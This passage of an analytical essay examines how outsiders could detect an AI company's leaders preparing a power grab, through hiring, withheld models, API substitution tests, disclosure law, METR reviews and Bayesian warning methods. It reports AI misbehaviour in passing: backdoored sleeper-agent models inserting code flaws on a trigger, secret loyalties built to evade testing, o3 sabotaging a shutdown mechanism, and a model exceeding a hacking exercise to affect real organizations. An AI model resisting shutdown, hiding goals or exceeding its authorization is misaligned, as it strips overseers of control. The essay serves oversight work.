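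The papers that companies still publish may also be a poor guide to their current work. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that companies may release code and data once they no longer provide a competitive edge. If so, outsiders are reading about work that mattered to the companies some time ago.

Companies also try to limit what others publish about them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public, fearing that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for such restrictions, but the same restrictions would also help someone conceal something worse.

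A narrower version of Flyorov's method might still work. An analyst could track individual researchers instead of counting a company's papers, and look for a group who had published regularly on one subject, stopped at about the same time, and stayed at the company without any related product appearing. This pattern would still produce false alarms. For example, an analyst could have noticed a gap in protein research from the AlphaFold authors as DeepMind moved them to other work.

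*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. Some interviewees described pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks, and a habit of boasting about new capabilities. If the boasting continues, a company that suddenly went quiet about a subject it used to advertise would deserve some attention, but outsiders would need other evidence to tell whether it was hiding a power grab or preparing a product launch.

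### When AI does the work

Staffing records become less informative as AI takes over work that once required new employees. At Anthropic, AI was already leading 26 percent of research and development in August 2026 and writing more than 90 percent of the code in September.

Suppose a hidden project requires as much work as 100 engineers can do in a year. Without AI, those engineers would make up almost 5 percent of the technical staff at an average company in Zeki's data, and hiring them would leave advertisements, profiles and probably visa applications. If AI did 90 percent of the work, the project would need only ten people, and the company could take them from its existing teams. If AI did 26 percent, the project would need 74, which might require hiring that outsiders could notice. Neither of these percentages, both from Anthropic, directly measures how much labor AI saves, since writing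 code is only part of an engineer's job and leading work is not the same as doing all of it.

AI companies are still hiring. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by roughly 152 percent a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97 percent. A handful of recruits for a secret project would be easy to miss among so many new employees. If hiring later slowed, automation would be the obvious explanation, and outsiders would have fewer potential informants and less hiring activity to examine.

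Unusually high output per employee could give outsiders reason to ask who or what was doing the work, for example if a subsidiary with 20 employees began delivering weapons designs that would normally take hundreds of engineers. A small workforce is not suspicious in itself, however. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that billion-dollar start-ups are already getting by with fewer staff, and that AI's part in this is unclear. The signal also depends on the output being visible. If a company used its AI to plan a coup, none of that work would appear in its sales or its papers, so its output per employee might look low.

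The removal of people whose job is to check on others could be more revealing. A plot could work with few recruits, but only if the safety researchers, security staff and internal auditors who might discover it are absent, powerless or cooperative. Some of these departures are visible to outsiders. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans, resigned within hours of each other. The company dissolved the team, and the news was public within days. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the company had given products priority over safety.

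A dispute over priorities and resources could plausibly explain that episode without a power grab. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Smaller or quieter removals could go unnoticed. American employers generally have to notify public authorities before mass layoffs, but the usual threshold is 50 jobs at one site, and an oversight team may have only ten people.

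A company could also replace its human reviewers with AI monitors for honest reasons, since people can't read millions of transcripts a week. Professional profiles might show that the reviewers had left, but not whether the monitors also covered the chief executive's use of the models, or who had permission to switch the monitors off.

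## Changes in who can use which AI models

Outsiders can see which models customers may use, on what terms and with what limits, but not who inside a company has permission to switch off its monitors or use its best model. Customer access matters because exclusive access to a much stronger model is one route to power. But 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them, so a private model is not suspicious in itself. Knowing how far ahead the model is and who controls it would be more useful.

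### The gap between finishing a model and releasing it

A model's release date is public immediately, but the date when the company's staff began using it usually isn't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used these internal dates in an assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that they place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Someone who tracks only releases could mistake the newest public model for the company's best while an unreleased successor is already helping to build the model after it.

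Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, identifies the company's most capable model as of July 15 as an unreleased internal one, called Model 2 in the report. Anthropic considered it slightly better overall than Mythos 5, though worse in some areas. The public therefore learned of Model 2 at least two weeks after staff had it, and possibly much later. The delay mattered little in this case, because such a slight lead would not give anyone the advantage a power grab would need.

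The same delay hides a larger lead when progress is faster:

Hidden lead = time the model stays internal × current speed of progress ÷ earlier speed

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a model kept back for three months would be ahead by what used to be six months of progress. METR would not have been surprised by a speed of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would make the hidden lead about four to nine months of progress at the old speed.

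Anthropic's public report gave a slightly different impression of that speed. According to Brinsa, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but readers did not learn how close to two the company's estimate was until November 5, about three months later.

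A company may have good reasons to keep a model internal. The model might be too expensive to offer to millions of people, have failed a safety test, or be only a step toward a better product. Outsiders have more reason to ask questions if the gap between the company's internal and public models keeps growing while competitors release comparable models, especially if the company stops explaining the delay.

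### Limited releases, shortages and special terms

Companies usually announce restrictions on access to their AI models because customers have to know about them. Outsiders can therefore often detect a restriction the same day, but the explanation they get comes from the company.

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, saying that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and that defenders needed time to fix them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay of Mythos among decisions that had improved safety at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, rejects the idea of a nefarious scheme and agrees that such decisions were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them, partly in ways the public couldn't see. Amodei also acknowledges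 that people could suggest ulterior motives for each decision, and the announcement is consistent with all of these explanations.

New usage limits could, in principle, reveal that a company had moved chips to a hidden project. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, saying that some people ran its coding tool around the clock and others shared or resold accounts. Heavy users complained that they were getting less for their money. A secret project that took a fifth of a company's computing might well make such limits necessary, but one that took 2 percent probably wouldn't, since a few weeks of growth in demand could have a larger effect.

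Companies also withdraw models, but usually old ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Some of those users were attached to the model and protested, but they could still use newer and stronger ones. It would be much stranger for a company to withdraw its strongest model from everyone else while its executives kept using it. Even then, a newly discovered security problem could explain the withdrawal, so an outsider would want to know whether staff had lost access too.

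Changes to a company's terms of service can show which customers it no longer wants. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies controlled by Chinese owners, citing national security. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, counts the refusal to sell to Chinese companies among the measures that cost Anthropic money, though a competitor could see the rule as politically convenient. A change that cut off groups that might oppose a power grab, such as domestic rivals, journalists, courts or an opposition party, would be more worrying.

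Versions made for governments deserve the closest attention, because a group attempting a power grab without its own weapons may need to use the state's. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material, which is obviously useful to agencies that work with it. But the public can't try the models or learn from the announcement who can change their instructions.

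Outsiders would know much less about Anthropic's military terms without its public dispute with the US Department of War. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department argued that a contractor shouldn't restrict lawful military operations. Neither side's position suggests a plot. But if a company and its government customer agree to remove a limit, neither has any reason to publicize it.

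### How outsiders test for a silent change

A company can change a model without announcing it. Most programs use a model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a question and returns an answer. The customer sees the model's name but can't inspect the model, so the provider could substitute a cheaper or altered one under the same name.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a way to detect this when the tester has an authentic copy of the model:

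1. Choose prompts that look like ordinary use, so that the provider can't recognize the test and answer it with the genuine model.
2. Send each prompt to the API, and run the same prompt several times on the authentic copy.
3. Score how typical each answer is of the authentic model, and rank the API's answer among the local ones.
4. Repeat for many prompts and check whether the API's answers are spread evenly across the ranks.

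The last step works because, if the two models are identical, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank from most to least typical. With nine local answers per prompt, there are ten possible ranks, so each should come up about 20 times in 200 prompts. If the API's answer is the least typical one 60 times, the two models almost certainly differ. Zhu and colleagues found that their test detected several kinds of change better than earlier methods, including compression, harmful retraining and replacement with a different model.

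Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2025) gives error rates for a related test, which compares the distributions of two sets of answers. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across various alterations. Someone who ran it every day on an unchanged model would get about 18 false alarms a year. The researchers also ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Compression to save money could explain many of these differences.

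Ordinary changes in settings, such as adding hidden instructions to every conversation or adjusting how randomly the model chooses its words, make testing harder. *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that such changes tend to shift all the answers together, whereas substituting a different model for some requests leaves individual answers that are very unlikely to come from the advertised one. Its method detected substitutions that affected only a small share of requests, and it kept false alarms under control across a range of honest providers. But it works only if some of the tester's own requests go to the substitute. If a company altered the model only for one ministry, a journalist's account would still receive answers from the advertised model.

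The leading companies don't publish their best models, so outsiders have no authentic copy to run. They can instead save a model's answers and repeat the same prompts later. This can reveal that the model has changed since the first recording, but not whether it was sound at the start. Companies also update models constantly to fix errors, cut costs and strengthen safeguards, so an outsider who detects an unannounced change has good reason to ask the company about it but little evidence of its purpose.

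### What outside tests can show about a secret loyalty

Outsiders can find a secret loyalty if it affects answers to common questions, as they did when Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views. Anyone with an account could repeat the question and publish the result, so exposure took days. A loyalty that responds to a rare trigger is much harder to find. If one prompt in a million sets it off, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of triggering it. A 95 percent chance would take about three million prompts, and the tester would still have to recognize the odd answer.

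Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents," models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A plotter could choose a far less obvious trigger than the date.

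Auditors do better when they have inside access to a model. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only question the model through an API, did not. The study tested only one model with one kind of goal, but its result agrees with Lamerton and Roger's experiment on secret loyalties. People should therefore be reassured very little when outside testing finds no hidden goal, though signs of one could be strong evidence that it exists.

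The test is even weaker if the company has much better AI than the testers, because that AI may have designed what they are looking for to evade detection. Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to the strongest models, and examining the training data and code as well as the finished model. Both measures require the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

Testing the public model also reveals little about what executives can use. They might have a different model, or the same one without the safeguards that customers get. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has had access that the public lacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and switched off the cyber safeguards that accompany general-release models such as Fable 5. In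 nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. An outsider with an ordinary Fable 5 account could not have reproduced those conditions.

Public use can expose problems because millions of people try things that the developer didn't think of. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident about the model's safety if the public hadn't already been using it for weeks. A model that stays inside the company doesn't get this public testing. Even METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which drew on unreleased models' scores, relied on records and interviews. METR neither requested nor received permission to try those models itself.

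### What companies must disclose about internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the most direct of the current rules. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

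The public never sees the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves a further gap. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, if they result from an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Executives who used an obedient model to plan a bloodless coup might fall outside all three categories, partly because the model would be under close human control.

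People also dispute what the published frameworks require of companies. Mowshowitz relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility. A framework that describes a company's general approach without making promises gives outsiders little to check. SB 53 may not last in its present form. In October 2026, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.

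The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the European market. They publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties since August 2, 2026. However, those duties mostly apply to models on the market, and the Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A company could argue that a model that only helps to build other models isn't covered.

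The White House Accord on Super Intelligence reaches further inside the companies but gives the public less information. Companies signed its voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 3, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. As of December 5, 2026, neither deadline has passed. An auditor could examine an internal model that the public doesn't know exists, but outsiders would benefit only if the auditor could publish its findings or alert someone able to act.

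Some outside evaluation has already begun. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. METR is no longer an outsider in the sense used here, but anyone can read its published conclusions.

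### What the public version of a risk report left out

In October 2026, METR compared Anthropic's public statements about its monitoring with what the company had written privately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

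METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable of catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

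This is direct evidence that a careful reader of public disclosures can reach the wrong conclusion about a company's internal controls. Leaving out examples for security or commercial reasons can mislead readers even if the company doesn't lie, and in this case it made the monitoring look better than it was. The review concerned models that might act on their own aims, whereas plotters would be giving the models orders. Plotters would still benefit from weak monitoring, and their instructions might look like ordinary work from senior staff.

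Other METR reviews found problems with Anthropic's reports on how far AI had automated research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its argument that the risk from such automation was low, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility almost four months after the date the report covered.

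METR's broader November assessment shows that outsiders can struggle to check a verdict even when it is published. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the confidential details could have helped competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. They left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," as METR put it.

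Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators do good work. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Under its agreement for the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, so readers knew where evidence was missing.

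## Telling a power grab from ordinary business

Redacting a report, holding back a model or hiding the owner of a building could help conceal a power grab, but companies also do these things because of competition, security, safety concerns and government secrecy. An outsider who finds an anomaly therefore has to ask how often it occurs at innocent companies.

### The land around Travis Air Force Base

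Between 2018 and 2023, a little-known company, Flannery Associates, bought more than 300 parcels in Solano County, California. According to ABC7 News, dozens of them bordered three sides of Travis Air Force Base. The company paid far above the going price, and KQED reports that officials began investigating it because the land was next to the base. John Garamendi, the local member of Congress, told KQED that nobody could work out where the money came from or what it was for.

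ABC30's *'Mystery company' buys $800M worth of land near Travis AFB* reports that Garamendi had heard several explanations, including a deep-water port, farming and a new city, and thought none of them made sense. But the buyers did want to build a city. They were Silicon Valley investors, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and the press revealed their role in late August, according to Fortune (2023). The company told another member of Congress that it needed secrecy to make the purchases it wanted, presumably because landowners would otherwise have raised their prices.

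The officials had good reason to be suspicious, since the land surrounded a base and the owners were hiding their identities. The company's lawyer had added to the suspicion by describing the buyers only as families who wanted to move money from shares into land. That explanation was strange but true, and its evasiveness concealed a property deal.

### Innocent explanations and how to check them

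Data center developers are secretive for similar reasons. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed over 30 proposals in 14 states and found that local officials had usually signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with apparent shell companies. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that anonymity can get a developer a better deal on land and subsidies.

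In Louisiana, officials signed nondisclosure agreements about a "Project Lightning," which turned out to be a $3.6 billion campus built by the publicly traded company Applied Digital. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive gives securities law as the main reason for the agreements. News of a new campus could affect the share price, and the agreements keep local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules.

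Each kind of signature has a common innocent explanation, which a further observation could usually help confirm or rule out.

| Signature | Commonest innocent explanation | Observation that would help to separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| A large data center with no named user | The developer is protecting its bargaining position or its tenant | Whether anyone names the user once the deal has closed and the site is running |
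| Heavy power use at a site listed as idle | Equipment tests before opening | Whether the use stops when the tests should end |
| Chips with no known owner | A smaller cloud company bought them, or they await installation | Whether paying customers or a working site appear |
| Orders for motors, drones or robots | A commercial product is on the way | Whether the company shows the product and finds buyers for it |
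| A burst of specialist hiring | The company is entering a new market | Whether rivals are hiring the same people, and whether a product follows |
| Researchers who stop publishing | The company is protecting trade secrets | Whether delayed papers or a related product come out later |
| A strong model that stays internal | It is too costly to offer or needs more safety testing | Whether independent testers get access, and who inside can use it |
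| New military contracts | The armed forces are buying a useful product | Whether the customer controls the model's instructions and can have others test it |

Most innocent explanations for secrecy imply that something will become public within a reasonable time, such as a tenant, a product or a paper. An outsider can write down what should appear and check later whether it did. If a data center has been running for a year and still has no identifiable user, bargaining over land no longer explains the secrecy. This check works less well against a group with a real business as cover, because its robots, for example, would have real buyers.

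### Likelihood ratios

How much an observation should change an outsider's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if a power grab is under way than if it is not:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the observation during a power grab ÷ probability of the same observation without one

Michigan Public describes a survey of data center projects in Virginia that found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of 31, or 81 percent. Even if every plotter who built a data center used one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2, so an outsider would learn almost nothing from finding one.

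The ratio can change as ordinary companies change their habits. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments, and Amazon and OpenAI followed in the autumn (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). The pledges don't always cover agreements that partners or contractors sign. But if only one ordinary project in five still used an agreement, the ratio could be as high as 5.

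Outsiders can measure how often a signature appears at ordinary companies, but nobody can measure how often it appears during AI power grabs, because there are no known cases. The rate at ordinary companies is still enough to set a ceiling on the ratio between the two. If one ordinary company in ten shows a signature, it can be at most 10 times as common during power grabs.

Bayes' rule combines the ratio with what the outsider believed beforehand. The CIA analyst Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, uses it in this form:

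New odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops move to a border. If an analyst judges this twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the odds of war double.

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the probability that a certain AI company is attempting a power grab is 1 in 1,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. An outsider then learns three things: the company has dissolved its internal audit team (likelihood ratio 5), it has kept its best model internal for much longer than its rivals do (3), and it has begun supplying several military commands in quick succession (2). If the three signals are independent, the calculation is:

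New odds = 1/999 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 30/999

Probability = 30 ÷ (30 + 999) = about 2.9 percent

The evidence has made a power grab almost 30 times as probable, yet about 33 of every 34 companies in this position would be innocent. To reach even odds, the outsider would need a combined likelihood ratio of 999, roughly what five independent signals with a ratio of 4 each would provide.

The result depends heavily on the prior probability. With a prior of 1 in 100, the same three signals would give 23 percent, and with 1 in 10,000 they would give 0.3 percent. Two careful people with different priors could therefore disagree about whether to worry even if they agreed about every signal.

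### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, both when there is a plot and when there isn't. In the example, the withheld model and the military contracts could easily have the same innocent cause, such as a lawful classified project for which the company has reserved its best model.

Suppose that among 100 companies attempting a power grab, 60 would withhold a model, 50 would win such contracts, and 30 would do both. Among 100 innocent companies, 20 would withhold a model and 25 would win the contracts. If the two were unrelated, only 5 innocent companies would do both, and the ratio for the pair would be 30 ÷ 5, or 6. But if classified projects often cause both, perhaps 10 innocent companies would do both, which would lower the ratio to 3 and the final probability from 2.9 to 1.5 percent.

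Zlotnick describes how this problem can grow during a crisis. A large country threatens a small neighbor, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. By the time the troops move, the analyst has already concluded that the large country is either going to invade or applying extreme pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely under the second explanation as under the first, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

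An outsider watching an AI company could end up in the same position. After two or three signs of a secret project, the best innocent explanation is that the company has a secret product. That would also explain most of the signs that follow, so they add less evidence of a power grab than they seem to. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Three newspaper reports on the same satellite image count as only one observation.

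### How many false alarms to expect

Even a good test raises many false alarms when people apply it often. If monitors check 20 organizations every week, and an innocent organization has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm at each check, the yearly total is:

20 organizations × 52 weeks × 0.01 = 10.4 false alarms

If each organization had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a power grab in any given year, there would be one attempt every 50 years on average. Monitors who caught every attempt would still raise about 520 false alarms for each one, or about 10 a year. If they tracked five signals separately, each with the same error rate, they would raise about 52 false alarms a year.

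The monitors could reduce false alarms to about one a decade by waiting for two independent signals to appear at the same organization in the same week. But they would also miss more real attempts. If each signal had a 50 percent chance of appearing during a real attempt, requiring both would lower the chance of detection to 25 percent.

Comparing companies removes some false alarms with fewer drawbacks. A new chip, a heat wave or a proposed law can affect the whole industry, so an alarm at one company deserves more attention than the same alarm at six companies at once.

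### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies developed a method called indications and warning to distinguish Soviet military exercises from preparations for an attack. Patton described it for the CIA in 1959 in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*. An indicator is a major action that an enemy must take before it is ready for war, and an indication is evidence that the enemy is taking or has taken that action.

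Analysts list the indicators before they have any evidence to interpret. Patton's lists range from long-term military preparations to actions just before an attack. Patton gives special weight to steps so costly or urgent that a country would probably take them only after deciding on war. Writing the list in advance makes it harder for analysts to decide that whatever they have just found must be suspicious.

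Outsiders also need to know what is normal. One of Patton's lists was for American embassy staff in Moscow, who might notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places. The missing fire engines would be a useful sign of civil defense preparations only if somebody knew where they were usually kept. For AI companies, a baseline could include the usual time between releases, the number of papers each research group publishes and the share of new sites with a named user. Outsiders would have to keep updating it because normal practice can change quickly, as it did with nondisclosure agreements.

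Finally, analysts decide how much evidence justifies each level of warning. Patton describes warnings that progress from general unease, to a statement that war may be imminent if certain further things happen, to a firm conclusion that an attack is coming. A committee from the main intelligence agencies reviewed the evidence together every week, and in a crisis it could send the White House a conclusion in less than an hour. Patton believed this joint review stopped specialists from raising false alarms.

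Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, tested how well such indicators separate one explanation from another. They asked five experienced people to score 28 of the 123 indicators on the official list against seven kinds of hostile action, from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis. The judges agreed closely about many indicators but had little or no agreement about others, partly because they understood the seven hypotheses differently.

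Ramsey and Boerner compared the scores for eight of the indicators and found that limited war and guerrilla war had very similar patterns, while a surprise attack looked quite different from either. Some indicators were also much more ambiguous than others. Expanded submarine operations pointed fairly clearly to preparations for general war, but new military codes had several possible explanations.

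An outsider could score signs of an AI power grab in the same way, but would need to add a column for ordinary peacetime activity, which Ramsey and Boerner left out. All seven of their hypotheses were actions hostile to the United States. For an AI company, the most important alternatives to a plot would be a product launch, a security scare and a classified contract.

Patton also admits that the method works less well when the forces for a limited attack are already in place and only the political decision is missing. A leading AI company is always in roughly that position, since it already has the chips, models and government customers. A group that used diversion could therefore skip most of the listed preparations.

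### From uncontrolled AI to human plotters

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies indications and warning to a different danger from AI, that of systems departing so far from their authorized limits that their operators can't prevent or undo the results. The February report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behavior.

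The warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these indicators, and at level 1 the behavior appears only in research. At level 2 there may be isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 they form a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, and measurable harm. At level 5, control has failed and corrective measures don't work.

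Much of this could also work for detecting human plotters. Outsiders could agree on a list of signs beforehand, separate what they fear from what they have observed, and raise the level of warning when different signs converge. The report's warnings about its method also apply. A danger may develop in a way nobody foresaw, and events may move faster than people can respond.

These indicators transfer badly to a plot led by the people who run the AI, though. Unauthorized acquisition of resources is a useful warning sign in an AI system because someone else limits what it may use, but a chief executive can authorize a private project and assign it chips through normal channels. An AI system that faithfully helps with the plot might also show no sign of scheming against its operators, since the operators are the plotters. A secretly loyal model is a partial exception, because it deceives at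 least some of the people who use it.

Researchers can also put an AI system through the same temptation many times, which they can't do with an executive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The warning levels would need to change as well, because measurable harm first appears at level 4, and a power grab might cause no measurable harm until it succeeds.

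### How soon to raise an alarm

People who favor acting on weak evidence point to the stakes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Forethought warns that a single person might be able to stage an AI-enabled coup, even in an established democracy. If it succeeded, there might be no chance to correct the mistake of waiting.

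A simple calculation captures this argument. If p is the probability of a power grab, acting is worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

At the 2.9 percent probability in the earlier example, acting is justified only if the harm it prevents is at least 33 times the harm of a false alarm. If the action would stop a real plot only half the time, a successful coup has to be about 67 times as bad as a false alarm. Losing a democracy could easily be that much worse than making an innocent company answer an awkward question, but shutting the company down would be a much more harmful mistake.

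People who favor a higher threshold worry that false accusations damage the monitors' own credibility. Officials were skeptical of Harry Markopolos's warnings about Bernard Madoff even though he had no history of false alarms. A group that had wrongly accused ten AI companies in the past year would find it even harder to get officials to listen. Zlotnick likewise wanted a warning method that could catch real surprises without constantly raising false alarms.

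A false alarm can also be expensive. In the late 1990s, American officials suspected that North Korea was hiding an underground nuclear facility at Geumchang-ri. According to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, the amount of excavated soil led some people to think the site could hold a reactor. When American inspectors visited in May 1999, they found only tunnels, almost all of them still bare rock, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After the visit, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million. The inspection settled the question, but the excavation had been a poor guide to the site's purpose.

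Rivals have their own reasons to accuse a company of a power grab. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring a company's computing can reveal how often it runs experiments and where its bottlenecks are. The warning is about a possible agreement between the United States and China, but a competitor would value the same information. A competitor might also benefit if an accusation, true or false, delayed a contract. A government could even use the accusation as a pretext to take control of the company, which would put its AI in the hands of another small group.

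Better measurements wouldn't settle the dispute. Daley notes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismological findings.

The high stakes are a convincing reason to watch AI companies closely and ask questions early, but a much weaker reason to accuse one. If monitors accused a company whenever the probability of a power grab reached 5 percent, about 19 of every 20 companies accused at that level would be innocent.

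### A proportionate first response

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out how governments could respond to ambiguous evidence about each other. They would first request clarification, then move on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters, and partial penalties. Journalists and researchers can't order any of these measures, but they can also start by asking for clarification.

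A useful question is narrow enough for an innocent company to answer without revealing much. "Who is using the data center that opened in March?" is better than asking whether the company is planning to seize power. Outsiders can also check a specific answer, for example by contacting a tenant the company names.

A refusal should change their minds only a little, because innocent companies often refuse. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of innocent companies would decline to answer and 90 percent of plotters would. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raise the probability in the earlier example from 2.9 to 5.1 percent. That might justify asking the company's board, its government customers or a regulator to request an independent audit.

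An audit could be much more informative. If 80 percent of innocent companies would accept one and pass, but only 10 percent of plotters would, a clean result is one-eighth as likely from a plotter as from an innocent company, and it lowers the 2.9 percent to about 0.4 percent. These rates depend on how much the auditor can examine. An auditor who saw only records selected by executives might pass plotters almost as often as innocent companies.

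Asking questions also warns the plotters that somebody has noticed. Outsiders should therefore save their images and documents before asking, and have them reviewed by someone who would not gain from the company's failure. A rival with worrying evidence would do better to give it to a regulator than to lead the accusation. To protect trade secrets, the auditor could publish only whether the company's records account for all its computing and whether anyone restricted the audit.

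## How AI changes open-source analysis and concealment

Before an outsider can ask a company a narrow question, somebody has to notice the unexplained building, find its permit, trace its owner and rule out a simple mistake. AI now does parts of this open-source analysis in seconds. But it can also produce false evidence, and the companies that outsiders most need to watch sell the best models for this analysis.

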